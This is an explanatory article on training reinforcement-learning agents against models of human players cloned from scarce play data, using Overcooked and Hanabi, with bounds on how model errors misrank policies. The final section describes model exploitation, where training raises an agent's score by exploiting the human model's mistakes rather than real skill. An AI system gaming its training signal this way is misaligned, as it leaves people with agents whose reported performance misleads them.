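# Learning a model of human behaviour from scarce play data for reinforcement learning, and when such models mislead agents

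## How is an agent trained against a model of a person?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. This takes an enormous amount of practice, which is easy to get from a computer game that runs by itself but hard to get when the environment includes a person. Designers of agents that play with people, help them or talk to them therefore often record a modest amount of human behaviour, fit a statistical model to it, and let the agent practise with the model instead. The idea is at least twenty years old. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reviewed it for telephone booking systems and other programs that hold spoken conversations.

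### A kitchen for two

The running example here is a cooking game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. It has become the usual test of whether an agent can cooperate with partners it has not met. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put the number of papers using it this way at over 700.

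Two cooks share a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At every step, each cook picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front (such as dropping an onion in a pot or picking up a dish). The original study used five kitchens. One is so tight that the cooks collide, and in another, called Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone.

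The standard vocabulary fits this game easily. The *state* is everything about the kitchen that matters at a given moment: where the cooks stand, what they hold, how many onions each pot contains. An *action* is one of the six moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or, as Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it, a function π from states to probability distributions over actions. The *return* is the total reward in one episode, so a game with four deliveries has a return of 80. Since chance and the partner both affect the return, designers compare policies by the average they would get over many games:

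J(π, H) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here the agent follows π, the partner follows H, r₁ is the reward at the first step, and T is the length of the game. (Training algorithms usually give later rewards slightly less weight. Nothing below depends on that.)

J has two arguments because a policy's score in a two-player game depends on its partner. The *best response* to a partner is the policy with the highest expected return alongside that partner. In *self-play*, the agent trains with copies of itself, so training favours policies with a high J(π, π).

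### Why not practise with people, or with copies?

Agents need far more practice than people can provide. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their agents for 3 billion steps, which takes roughly a day in a simulator that runs about 30,000 steps a second. To test the finished agents, they paid 73 people to each play a 200-step game with every agent in the comparison. The simulator can run that much play in a few seconds. Schatzmann and colleagues describe the same obstacle in dialogue systems, where tests with real users need so many subjects that development becomes slow and costly.

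Self-play needs no human data, and agents trained this way have beaten human experts in competitive games such as Go. In cooperative games, however, they can learn conventions that fail with partners from outside their training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their own copies, but if each training run picks among the nine at random, agents from two separate runs match only one time in nine. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis et al., 2021) gives the example of robots that learn in self-play either to swerve left or to swerve right when they meet, and crash half the time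 with a robot from another run.

Zhang and colleagues placed each agent from a self-play population in the bottom left corner of a ring-shaped kitchen, holding an onion. Some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks keep to the same one.

A habit of this sort is a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the term as the philosopher David Lewis did, to mean a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. The conventions that matter most below give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and the card game Hanabi has many of these.

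In Hanabi, the players work as one team to build a stack of cards for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or tries to play one. A hint uses one of eight shared information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card regains a token. If a played card does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

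Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out both the colour and the rank of 25 cards. So people read more into a hint than it literally conveys. If a teammate points out one red card, it is probably playable, because there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Agents trained by self-play also develop extra meanings, but arbitrary ones. One agent that Bard and colleagues trained used colour hints to mark the teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, and another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. In two-player games these agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves and far less with one another, in some cases close to zero.

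Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why the same method does so well at Go. In both, the agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the game ends with a reward for the agent.

In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's reward to be low. The agent plans for a perfect opponent, so it goes right, which guarantees it 3, more than going left would. The human should then go left to limit the agent to 3, but goes right by mistake, and the agent gets 7.

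In the cooperative tree, both players want a high reward. The best outcome, 8, is on the left branch, so the agent goes left and relies on the human to complete the plan. The human makes a mistake again, and the reward is 1, the worst outcome available.

If the human errs with probability p, the agent's plan is worth 3 + 4p in the competitive tree and 8 − 7p in the cooperative one. The competitive plan is never worth less than 3, so an agent can follow it without knowing p. The cooperative plan loses value as p rises and can be worth as little as 1. If the cooperative tree also offered a safe 5, going for the 8 would be the better choice only if people erred less than three times in seven. An agent can't learn p by practising against perfect partners, because p depends on how often people make mistakes.

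A competitive agent is guaranteed a minimum payoff only when it plans for the worst case. An agent that plays a best response to a model of its opponent, in poker for instance, loses this guarantee because a real opponent may find replies that the model never makes. Competitive agents trained against human models are therefore also exposed to the models' errors.

### The four steps

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call the standard procedure "behavioral cloning play". It goes as follows.

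Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing in pairs through a web page, recruiting them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded games that were cut short or very poor, which left 12 to 17 games for each kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. That gave about 18,000 steps per kitchen, or 36,000 examples of a person choosing an action, since every game has two players.

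**Fit a human model.** The usual method is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: given the state, guess what the person did. The model, written Ĥ, is a neural network that takes in a description of the state and puts out a probability for each action. Fitting it means adjusting the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log Ĥ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

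where sᵢ is the i-th recorded state, aᵢ is the action the person took there, and N is the number of examples. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what people actually did. If it gave the person's action a probability of one half, that example adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred, 4.6. A model that knew nothing and spread its bets evenly over the six kitchen actions would average 1.79. Confident mistakes are what the loss punishes hardest.

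Because they had few games, Carroll and colleagues used a small network and gave it a hand-picked summary of the state, such as the positions of the nearest onion, dish and pot relative to the player. In Hanabi no player sees the whole state, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss with a network that takes in the full history of what a player has seen and done. The loss does not include the score in either game. The model learns to predict people's moves one at a time, in the situations that came up in the recordings.

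**Make the model part of the environment.** In a two-player game the next state depends on both players' actions. Once the partner is a fixed model, the designer can average over its actions:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b Ĥ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The rules of the game determine P, the chance of reaching state s′ when the agent does a and the partner does b. P̂ is the chance of reaching s′ when the agent does a and the partner's action is drawn from the model. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes the other player as having become part of the environment's transition dynamics. For example, suppose the agent is carrying an onion towards a narrow gap, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the partner waits and 0.3 that the partner steps into the gap as well. Training treats the partner blocking the gap as a random event in the environment that happens three times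 in ten. This leaves a one-player problem that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run on.

**Run reinforcement learning.** Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that plays batches of games, makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. The aim is

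π̂ = the π that maximises J(π, Ĥ)

which is the best response to the human model. Yang and colleagues note that computing it exactly is infeasible in a complex game, so in practice π̂ is an approximation. There is also a snag that has nothing to do with the model's accuracy. When the agent trained with a competent human model from the start, it tended to let the model do all the cooking and never learned to cook itself. On four of the five kitchens Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and phased in the human model gradually, so that the agent was practising with the model alone only after 3 to 7 million steps. Even 3 million steps is 7,500 games of the 400-step length they used for testing. Their human recordings for one kitchen would fill about 45.

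Dialogue researchers use the same method under other names. The agent is the dialogue manager, which decides whether to ask a question, confirm an answer or look something up, and the human model is a *user simulator* fitted to recorded conversations. Schatzmann and colleagues give a reason besides cost to build a simulator. A fixed set of recordings may not contain the best strategy, whereas a simulator will respond to anything the system tries, including strategies that no earlier system used. Its responses to those new strategies are extrapolations that nobody has checked against a real user.

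### What training maximises and what the designer wants

The designer wants the policy that maximises J(π, H), where H is the real person, but the procedure finds the policy that maximises J(π, Ĥ). The two would be the same if the model were perfect. Yang and colleagues assume that the agent will be able to collaborate with people if Ĥ is close enough to H, but they don't say how close is enough or in which situations the closeness matters. The assumption has some support, since the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained on their small recordings generally worked better with real people than self-play agents did. But training measures only J(π, Ĥ), so it cannot show when a gain with the model is not a gain with people.

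H is a simplification. People differ, so H is best read as a person drawn at random from those the agent will meet, and J(π, H) as an average over them. Zhang and colleagues write their training objective this way, as an expectation over a distribution of partners. People also change as they play. Carroll and colleagues treated human behaviour as a fixed policy, but note that their real players learned the agent's habits during a game and worked around them, which a cloned model cannot do.

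### Human models and human proxies

Testing with people is expensive too, so researchers often build a second model of people, called a *human proxy*, which they keep out of training and use only to score the finished agent. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings at random into two halves, cloned a human model from one half for the agent to train with, and cloned a proxy from the other. Dizdarević and colleagues fitted Hanabi proxies to more than 147,000 games from an online site, refined them using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from human play, and put them on a server. Competitors get 3,079 recorded games to learn from and a single run of 1,000 test games with the proxies, which they cannot inspect or train against.

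Keeping the proxy hidden stops an agent from fitting itself to that particular model, but the proxy may still behave differently from a person. Two clones made by the same method from two halves of the same recordings are likely to share many mistakes, and an agent that benefits from a shared mistake will score well in both training and the test. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* observes that the field increasingly uses such clones in place of people in evaluation. Carroll and colleagues thought their human model was very likely closer to their proxy than to any real player, so they also recruited 60 people to play with the agents.

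## Why does a small amount of play give an inaccurate model?

The human model Ĥ can misrepresent people in at least five ways. More games of the same kind would reduce the noise in its estimates and cover situations missing from the first recordings. They would not help if the model treats different people as one, ignores that people change as they learn, or is trained on filtered records.

### Too few visits to each situation

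Suppose that people at a certain spot in the kitchen step into the narrow gap with probability p, and that the recordings contain n independent visits to that spot. The obvious estimate of p is the fraction of visits on which they stepped in. Its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and five visits, the standard error is about 0.22. The estimate will be 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher, three times in eight. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 visits. Uncommon actions can be missing from the record entirely. If people take an action one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five visits contain no example of it.

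Recordings also contain fewer independent examples than time steps. A cook who waits by the pot for ten steps adds ten examples to the data but may have made only one decision.

A neural network reduces the problem because it doesn't estimate each state separately. It makes similar predictions for states with similar descriptions, so each prediction draws on many examples. But the model will be wrong wherever people behave differently in two states that the network treats as alike. Carroll and colleagues made this tradeoff deliberately when they used a hand-picked summary in the kitchen game. The summary reduces noise, but the model can't account for anything people respond to that the designers left out.

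### Situations missing from the recordings

In a state unlike any in the recordings, the network still produces six probabilities, which depend on its architecture and starting weights. Yang and colleagues point out that a network with random starting weights tends to spread its probability widely. Training from such weights amounts to assuming that people behave almost at random until the data show otherwise. For example, when two human cooks get stuck face to face in a passage, one will usually back out, but the clone may move about for a long time if no recorded pair ever got stuck there.

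One slip also tends to lead to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard result. Let ε be the probability that the clone makes a mistake at a given step, measured in the states that people reach, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the clone's total cost can exceed the person's by as much as

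T²ε

A clone has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability at most ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. A clone that errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers will be off course for about 70 steps on average in a 400-step game, and about 250 in an 800-step game. If it recovered at once from every mistake, the averages would be 0.4 and 0.8 steps.

The square arises because ε is the clone's error rate in states that people reach, but the clone also has to act in states that its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost would be at most uTε if the error rate were still ε in those states and a person taking over could always repair a mistake at a cost of at most u.

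How bad this is in practice has been a long argument. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without extra assumptions no algorithm escapes the quadratic growth, even one that can consult the demonstrator during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then showed that some ordinary assumptions are enough to escape it. Their network uses the same weights at every step and minimises the cross-entropy loss. The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and the network is flexible enough to represent that behaviour. With n recorded episodes, the clone's expected return then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

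8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where R is the largest possible return, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The length of the episode matters only through R, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T at worst. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the clones worse once they had rescaled the rewards.

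The kitchen clones meet the conditions about shared weights and the loss, but not the one about the demonstrator, because people vary their actions. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators act partly at random, the number of recorded episodes needed can grow with T². The problem is milder in games with a handful of buttons than in tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, where errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent this exponential growth.

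Clones of human Hanabi players fail badly even with plenty of data. Dizdarević and colleagues trained plain clones on 101,096 two-player games, none of which scored zero. When two of these clones each played with copies of itself, they scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones, trained on 46,525 games, scored zero in 76% and 66% of games.

The clone also encounters unfamiliar states when an agent trains with it. The recordings are of people playing with people, and an agent that plays differently will create situations that no human pair did.

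### Different people averaged together

Suppose half the people recorded in a ring-shaped kitchen always circle clockwise and the other half always circle anticlockwise. Suppose also that the state description omits the direction the cook is facing, which would reveal the last step. A memoryless clone sees only the current state, so the best it can do is give each direction a probability of 0.5. These are exactly the right probabilities for the next step of a randomly chosen person.

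As a partner, though, the clone behaves unlike anyone in the recordings. Every real cook always keeps one direction for five steps. The clone chooses afresh at each step, so it must repeat its first choice four times to do the same, which happens 1 time in 16. After five steps it is on average less than two tiles from where it began.

More recordings of the same kind do not change this memoryless clone. A clone with memory would have to guess only the first step, after which it could infer the direction from the history. Its average cross-entropy loss over five steps could fall to 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the memoryless clone.

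The guarantee of linear growth fails here too, because no memoryless model can represent this mixture of people. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the true behaviour lies outside the set of models available to the learner. Error is measured as the squared distance between the model's distribution over whole episodes and the real one. Even if some available model has an error within ε², cross-entropy fitting can produce one whose error is of order ε²T, where T is the number of steps in an episode. Every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same weakness, and the paper's estimator that avoids it takes too much computation to use in practice.

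A single person can cause the same problem. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that human demonstrators inevitably draw on things the recording doesn't contain, such as their own earlier actions and preferences. Robot clones often predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before observing the scene again, but it was unclear why this helped. Zeng and colleagues trained a network that saw only two frames to clone programmed demonstrators, some of which used memory. Clones of the demonstrators without memory did best, or close to it, when they observed the scene after every action. Clones of the demonstrators with memory did better when they carried out more actions between observations, much as the kitchen clone would if it picked a direction and kept to it for five steps. This benefit disappeared once the network had a long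 enough history as input.

They trained on 200 or more demonstrations per task and found that the demonstrator's use of memory mattered more than compounding mistakes. They suspect that compounding mistakes matter more when data are scarcer, as they usually are for human models. Adding memory also has a drawback when data are scarce, because two games rarely share the same history, so there are few examples of each.

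### People who learn while they play

A clone with fixed behaviour averages over time as well as over people. Suppose a new partner steps into the gap 60% of the time in the first minutes, but learns to wait and steps in only 10% of the time by the end. A clone fitted equally to both periods steps in 35% of the time throughout, which is too rarely at the start and too often at the end. Because the clone never learns, an agent that trains with it gains nothing from having habits that a person could learn quickly.

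Memory helps with some of this. The Hanabi models of Dizdarević and colleagues take the history of the current game as input, so they can respond differently after a partner does something unexpected. But each recorded game is a separate training example, so nothing a pair learned in one game carries over to the next. The recordings also show people adapting only to other people, so they contain no examples of how somebody would adjust to a strange artificial partner.

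### Filtered records

Researchers often discard bad games, as Carroll and colleagues did with very poor ones, because they want a competent model. Selecting games by their result changes how people appear to play. Suppose half the players in some position take a risk that fails three times in ten and ruins the game when it fails. Once the ruined games are discarded, 50 cautious games and 35 risky ones remain out of every 100. A clone fitted to them assigns a probability of 0.41 to taking the risk, when the true value is 0.5, and it has no examples of what people do after a failure.

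The 1,858 two-player Hanabi games that Dizdarević and colleagues released all scored between 13 and 25. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* compares them with 425 games, not selected by score, from the same website. The average score is 23.45 in the released games and 18.52 in the others. Playing a card that no hint has touched looks reckless on a literal reading. Such plays make up 1.7% of plays in the released games and 5.4% in the others.

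Both sets come from one community, whose members publish and teach a written system of conventions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, expect these players to use conventions more heavily than most and warn against treating the games as a sample of casual play. A clone of these games models trained club players and would make poor predictions about a family playing at home.

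### What a clone of human Hanabi play lost

A clone's score or prediction loss is a single number, so it doesn't show which habits the clone has kept. In an experiment in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026), Fukushima and Puphal checked these habits one convention at a time.

Their measure is the *convention gap*, which Fukushima and colleagues had introduced a month earlier. For every card played, they compute the probability that the play fails, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then:

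convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

For example, hints might have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5, when the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Eight unseen cards fit these hints, and three of them can be played (a red 2 and two blue 4s), so the literal failure probability is 5/8. If people who play such cards fail only one time in eight, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate is 50 percentage points.

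Over many games, the gap approaches zero if hints and other moves convey nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap shows that they conveyed more. The extra information need not come from a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. In the 425 games the gap was +26.2 points. It was +23.6 for pairs who played together only once and +26.6 for pairs with five or more games, so learning about a particular partner adds little in this community.

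The most important convention here is *indirect reference*, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. In 193 plays, people responded to a colour hint about one card by playing another that they had received no hint about. Based on the hints' literal meaning, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

Fukushima and Puphal cloned human play from 1,700 of the released games and kept the other 158 for checking. As a control, they cloned an artificial agent called level 5, the last stage of off-belief learning, a training method that uses no human data. Both clones had the same network, settings, amount of data and number of training steps. If cloning doesn't work at this scale, the clone of level 5 should also lose the conventions of the agent it copies.

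They registered four predictions before training. They expected the control clone to keep its source's conventions, and the human clone to keep the common colour-hint convention but lose indirect reference and plays of unhinted cards. They also expected more data to preserve more conventions, and the human clone to coordinate worse with copies of itself than the control clone would. The results matched these predictions, although the last comparison was close to a tie, with the human clone scoring zero in every game with its copies and the control clone scoring zero in 97.2% of them. To get usable measurements, they paired each clone with level 5 for 500 games and counted only the clone's plays.

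The human clone kept the most common convention, playing the newest card immediately after a partner points it out by colour. Its gap there was +59.9 points, compared with +56.8 for level 5. The results were very different in rarer situations.

| Situation | Share of plays in the released games | Gap: people, games not selected by score | Gap: people, released games | Gap: human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
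| Just after a colour hint about another card | 1.08% | +61.3 | +48.9 | −5.7 |
| Just after a rank hint about another card | 0.81% | +41.1 | +39.9 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, no hint on it | 1.1% | +48.8 | +37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, no hint on it | 0.7% | +43.2 | +35.3 | −17.6 |

The rows overlap because a player responding to a hint about another card often plays an unhinted one. A negative gap means plays fail more often than the literal odds predict. When the human clone played an unhinted newest card, the play failed 95.5% of the time. The clone had learned to make such plays without learning when people make them.

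Part of the human clone's loss may come from a mismatch with its partner, level 5. Level 5 rarely uses indirect reference, so even a perfect copy of a human player would sometimes read a meaning into its hints that wasn't there, and fail. In the same paper, level 5 fails on 0.8% of the cards it plays straight after a colour hint from its own copy, and on 13.3% when the hint comes from a level-1 agent, which was trained to take hints literally. Fukushima and Puphal answer that the control clone had a gap of +2.6 on unhinted newest cards with the same partner, so the partner alone can't explain the gap of −32.0. But the control had learned from level 5 and had no human habits to misapply.

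Even so, rarity fits the pattern better than importance does. The cross-entropy loss counts each recorded action equally, so a situation that makes up 1% of the examples contributes roughly 1% of the loss, however important it is. The released games contain 736 plays of unhinted cards and about 13,000 plays made straight after a colour hint about the card. Indirect reference has a gap of +61.3, larger than the +40.9 for people's immediate plays after a colour hint, so it should have survived if cloning preserved whatever people rely on most.

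The control clone probably provides the cleanest evidence, because it was tested against the agent it had learned from. It kept its source's overall pattern of gaps, with a correlation of 0.929. But on unhinted newest cards, which make up only 0.8% of level 5's plays, level 5 had a gap of +23.5 and its clone had a gap of only +2.6. So a rare habit weakened here too, even though no human player was involved. In a separate series of tests, the clone's correlation with its source rose from 0.842 to 0.916 and then 0.967 as its training set grew from 1,858 games to 5,000 and then 20,000.

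However, a large gap is only a rough sign of importance. Blocking the convention that contributed most to level 5's total gap lowered level 5's score by 0.39 points a game, while blocking equally frequent plays at random lowered it by 0.27, apparently because other conventions took over. Nobody has measured the effect of indirect reference this way, because none of the artificial agents uses it often enough to block.

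Fukushima and Puphal limit their conclusions to plain cloning with default settings on 1,700 to 18,300 training games, and they note that the −32.0 is based on few plays. They did not test the proxies in the Hanabi benchmark, which were trained on far more games. The clones of level 5 improved steadily with more data, so Fukushima and Puphal leave open whether clones trained on that many games would keep the rare human conventions.

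## How does an error in the model put policies in the wrong order?

An inaccurate human model does no harm if the agent still ends up with the policy that works best with people. Training uses the model only to compare policies, so the errors that matter are the ones that change a comparison. Write the model's error for a policy π as

e(π) = J(π, Ĥ) − J(π, H)

The model's error for a policy is the policy's expected return with the model minus its expected return with real people. The error is positive when the model overestimates the policy's return and negative when the model underestimates it.

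### When two policies change places

Suppose policy A is better than policy B with real people. The model puts B first when J(B, Ĥ) > J(A, Ĥ). Replacing each side by the true return plus the error, and rearranging, gives

e(B) − e(A) > J(A, H) − J(B, H)

The left side is how much more the model overrates B than A, and the right side is A's true lead over B. The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order exactly when the left side is larger.

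An error that changes every policy's predicted score by the same amount doesn't affect their order. If the clone is a slow cook and every policy scores 40 points (two deliveries) less with it than with people, the predictions are too low but the order is still right. Smaller errors can change the order if they raise some scores and lower others. For example, if policy A truly earns 100 points and policy B earns 98, underrating A by 1 and overrating B by 2 puts B first, with 100 points to A's 99.

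The same algebra limits what the agent can lose. Let π* be the best policy with people and π̂ the best policy with the model. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* with the model,

J(π*, H) − J(π̂, H) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*)

So the loss can come from overrating the policy that training picks or from underrating the one it should have picked. For example, a clone that never backs out of a blocked passage underrates any policy that relies on people to back out. The agent then learns to avoid the passage, and nothing in training shows that it has missed a better policy.

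### A bound on the error

How large can e(π) be? The standard answer is a result called the simulation lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states in a step-by-step form. It needs a measure of how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. The usual one is the total variation distance,

TV(s) = ½ Σ_b |H(b | s) − Ĥ(b | s)|

which is 0 if the model's probabilities in state s are exactly right and 1 if the model and the person never choose the same action there. If people step into the gap half the time and otherwise wait, and the model puts the chance of stepping in at 0.6, the distance is 0.1.

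Let each step's reward lie between 0 and R, and let the game last T steps. Now imagine a game in which the real person plays the first t steps and the model then takes over. Call the agent's expected return in that game W_t. With t = 0 the model plays throughout, so W₀ = J(π, Ĥ). With t = T the person plays throughout, so W_T = J(π, H). The error is the sum of the changes in between:

e(π) = (W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W_{T−1} − W_T)

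The bracket W_{t−1} − W_t compares two games that differ only at step t, where the model chooses the partner's action in one and the person chooses it in the other. In both games, the person plays every step before t and the model plays every step after t. Both games therefore have the same distribution of states at step t, which is the distribution that π and the real person produce together.

From step t onwards there are T − t + 1 rewards left, so the rest of the game is worth between 0 and (T − t + 1)R, whatever the partner does. Moving a share TV(s) of the probability from some actions to others can change the expected return by at most TV(s) times that range. Replacing T − t + 1 by T, which can only make the bound larger, and adding up the brackets gives

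|e(π)| ≤ T·R · Σₜ E[TV(sₜ)]

where the expectation runs over the states sₜ that π and the real person reach together. If people have memory or differ from one another, sₜ has to include the history of the game.

If the expected distance is ε at every step, the bound is T²Rε, which grows with the square of the game's length, like the worst case for a clone's own mistakes. It is also very loose, since with 400 steps and ε = 0.01 it comes to 1,600R, although no game can return more than 400R. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces the excess to the usual proof, which can count a total misplaced probability greater than 1. Tracking the probability that the two games have already diverged corrects this. If the distance is at most 0.01 in every state, the corrected bound for 400 steps is about 303R.

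That is still three quarters of the largest possible return, so a bound of this kind is unlikely to certify a model fitted to a few dozen games. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) derives a similar guarantee that an agent's return with a human partner will not fall far if the person's action probabilities are close enough to those of some partner the agent trained with. In practice, these results are useful for identifying which of the model's errors matter.

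### Why accuracy on the recordings is not enough

Behaviour cloning reduces the average error over states that people reached while playing with each other, but the bound uses the average error over states that the agent and a person reach together. These two sets of states can be very different.

Suppose one situation makes up 1 in 1,000 of the recorded steps, and the model is off by a distance of 0.5 there and perfect everywhere else. Its average distance on the recordings is 0.0005, which looks excellent. If the agent learns to cause that situation on 1 step in 10, the average distance in its own games is 0.05, a hundred times as much.

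*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) expresses this with a coverage constant κ. If no policy under consideration visits any situation more than κ times as often as it appears in the data, the average error in the agent's games is at most κ times the average error on the data. In the example, κ has to be at least 100. If the agent can reach a situation that is missing from the recordings, no finite κ exists and the guarantee doesn't hold. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly splits the error into the model's error on the data, which is the only part that a better fit reduces, and the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data.

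The loss can also make a model's error look smaller than it is. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard inequality that relates cross-entropy to total variation distance. If a model's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by x, its average total variation distance can be as large as √(x/2). For example, a model with a loss of 0.70 where 0.68 was possible can have an average distance of 0.1.

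Ross and Bagnell also bound how much worse the learned policy can be than any rival policy. Leaving aside imperfect optimisation, the bound is the model's error on the data multiplied by a constant and by the average of two mismatch factors. The first is how much more often the rival visits some situation than that situation appears in the data. They consider this mismatch unavoidable, because nobody can expect to match a strategy that the data barely contain. The second is the same ratio for the learned policy, and it is the main problem because the designer collects the data before that policy exists. They prove that in some environments the loss is as large as the bound allows.

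Their experiments with a simulated helicopter suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived environments. They fitted a model to data from one of three sources: small random disturbances around the desired flight path, an expert controller, or the expert with noise added to its commands. They then computed a controller from the model. In each of two hovering tasks, only one of the three sources led to a good controller.

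### Leaving a dish for the partner

A small example shows how often scarce data produce a ranking error. Suppose the agent is holding a dish. It can carry the dish to the pot itself, which earns 6, or leave it on a counter for the partner, which earns 10 if the partner takes it and nothing otherwise. Partners actually take it half the time, so leaving it earns 5 on average and carrying it is better.

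The designer doesn't know the true probability and estimates it from n recorded occasions as p̂, the fraction on which the partner took the dish. The value of carrying doesn't depend on the partner, so its error is zero. The error in the value of leaving the dish is 10(p̂ − 0.5). Carrying is actually better by 1, so the model wrongly ranks leaving the dish first when p̂ is above 0.6.

With five occasions, that means the partner took the dish on four or five of them. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of outcomes, 5 contain four successes and 1 contains five, so the chance is 6/32, or 18.8%. (Three successes out of five give a tie, which counts here as the right choice. Settling ties by a coin flip would raise the chance of a mistake to 34%.)

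Suppose there are ten places to leave the dish. Partners take it half the time at each place, so leaving it is always the wrong choice. The designer estimates each probability from separate occasions. The chance that all ten estimates stay at or below 0.6 is 0.8125¹⁰, or about 13%, so in about 87% of datasets at least one place looks better than carrying the dish.

| Recorded occasions per place | Chance that one given place looks better than carrying | Chance that at least one of ten does |
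|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 76% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 16% |

This happens only if the ten errors are independent. If all ten options depended on a single estimated probability, either all ten would look better than carrying or none would, and the chance with five occasions would stay at 18.8%. Real policies fall between these two cases because they share some situations but not others.

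### Searching over many policies

In the dish example, the estimate for each place is unbiased, so it averages 5, the true value, across datasets. But the highest of the ten estimates is biased upward, averaging about 8.3 with five occasions per place. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value, including carrying, would expect to earn 8.3 on average but would actually earn about 5.1. It would have earned 6 by ignoring the data and always carrying the dish.

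Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If a decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that option's true value will on average fall short of the estimate, even when no estimate is biased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good.

A policy can fall short of its estimated value and still be the best choice, though. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), by Smith and Winkler, gives recomputed figures for a choice among three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high, but no choice is worse than another. When their true values are 1 apart, the average excess is 0.54 and the best option is passed over 27% of the time. When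 they are 2 apart, the excess falls to 0.21 and the error rate to 8%. An inflated training score is therefore a poor sign of whether the agent has learned the wrong policy. Wrong choices are most common among options of nearly equal value, where they also do the least harm.

Reinforcement learning doesn't list policies and pick one, but it selects in the same way. It repeatedly changes the policy and keeps what raises

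J(π, Ĥ) = J(π, H) + e(π)

An increase in either term raises the training score by the same amount. *Model exploitation* occurs when the second term rises because the model makes mistakes that real people don't. It can happen without any intention to cheat, and a longer search over a richer set of policies gives it more chances to occur.

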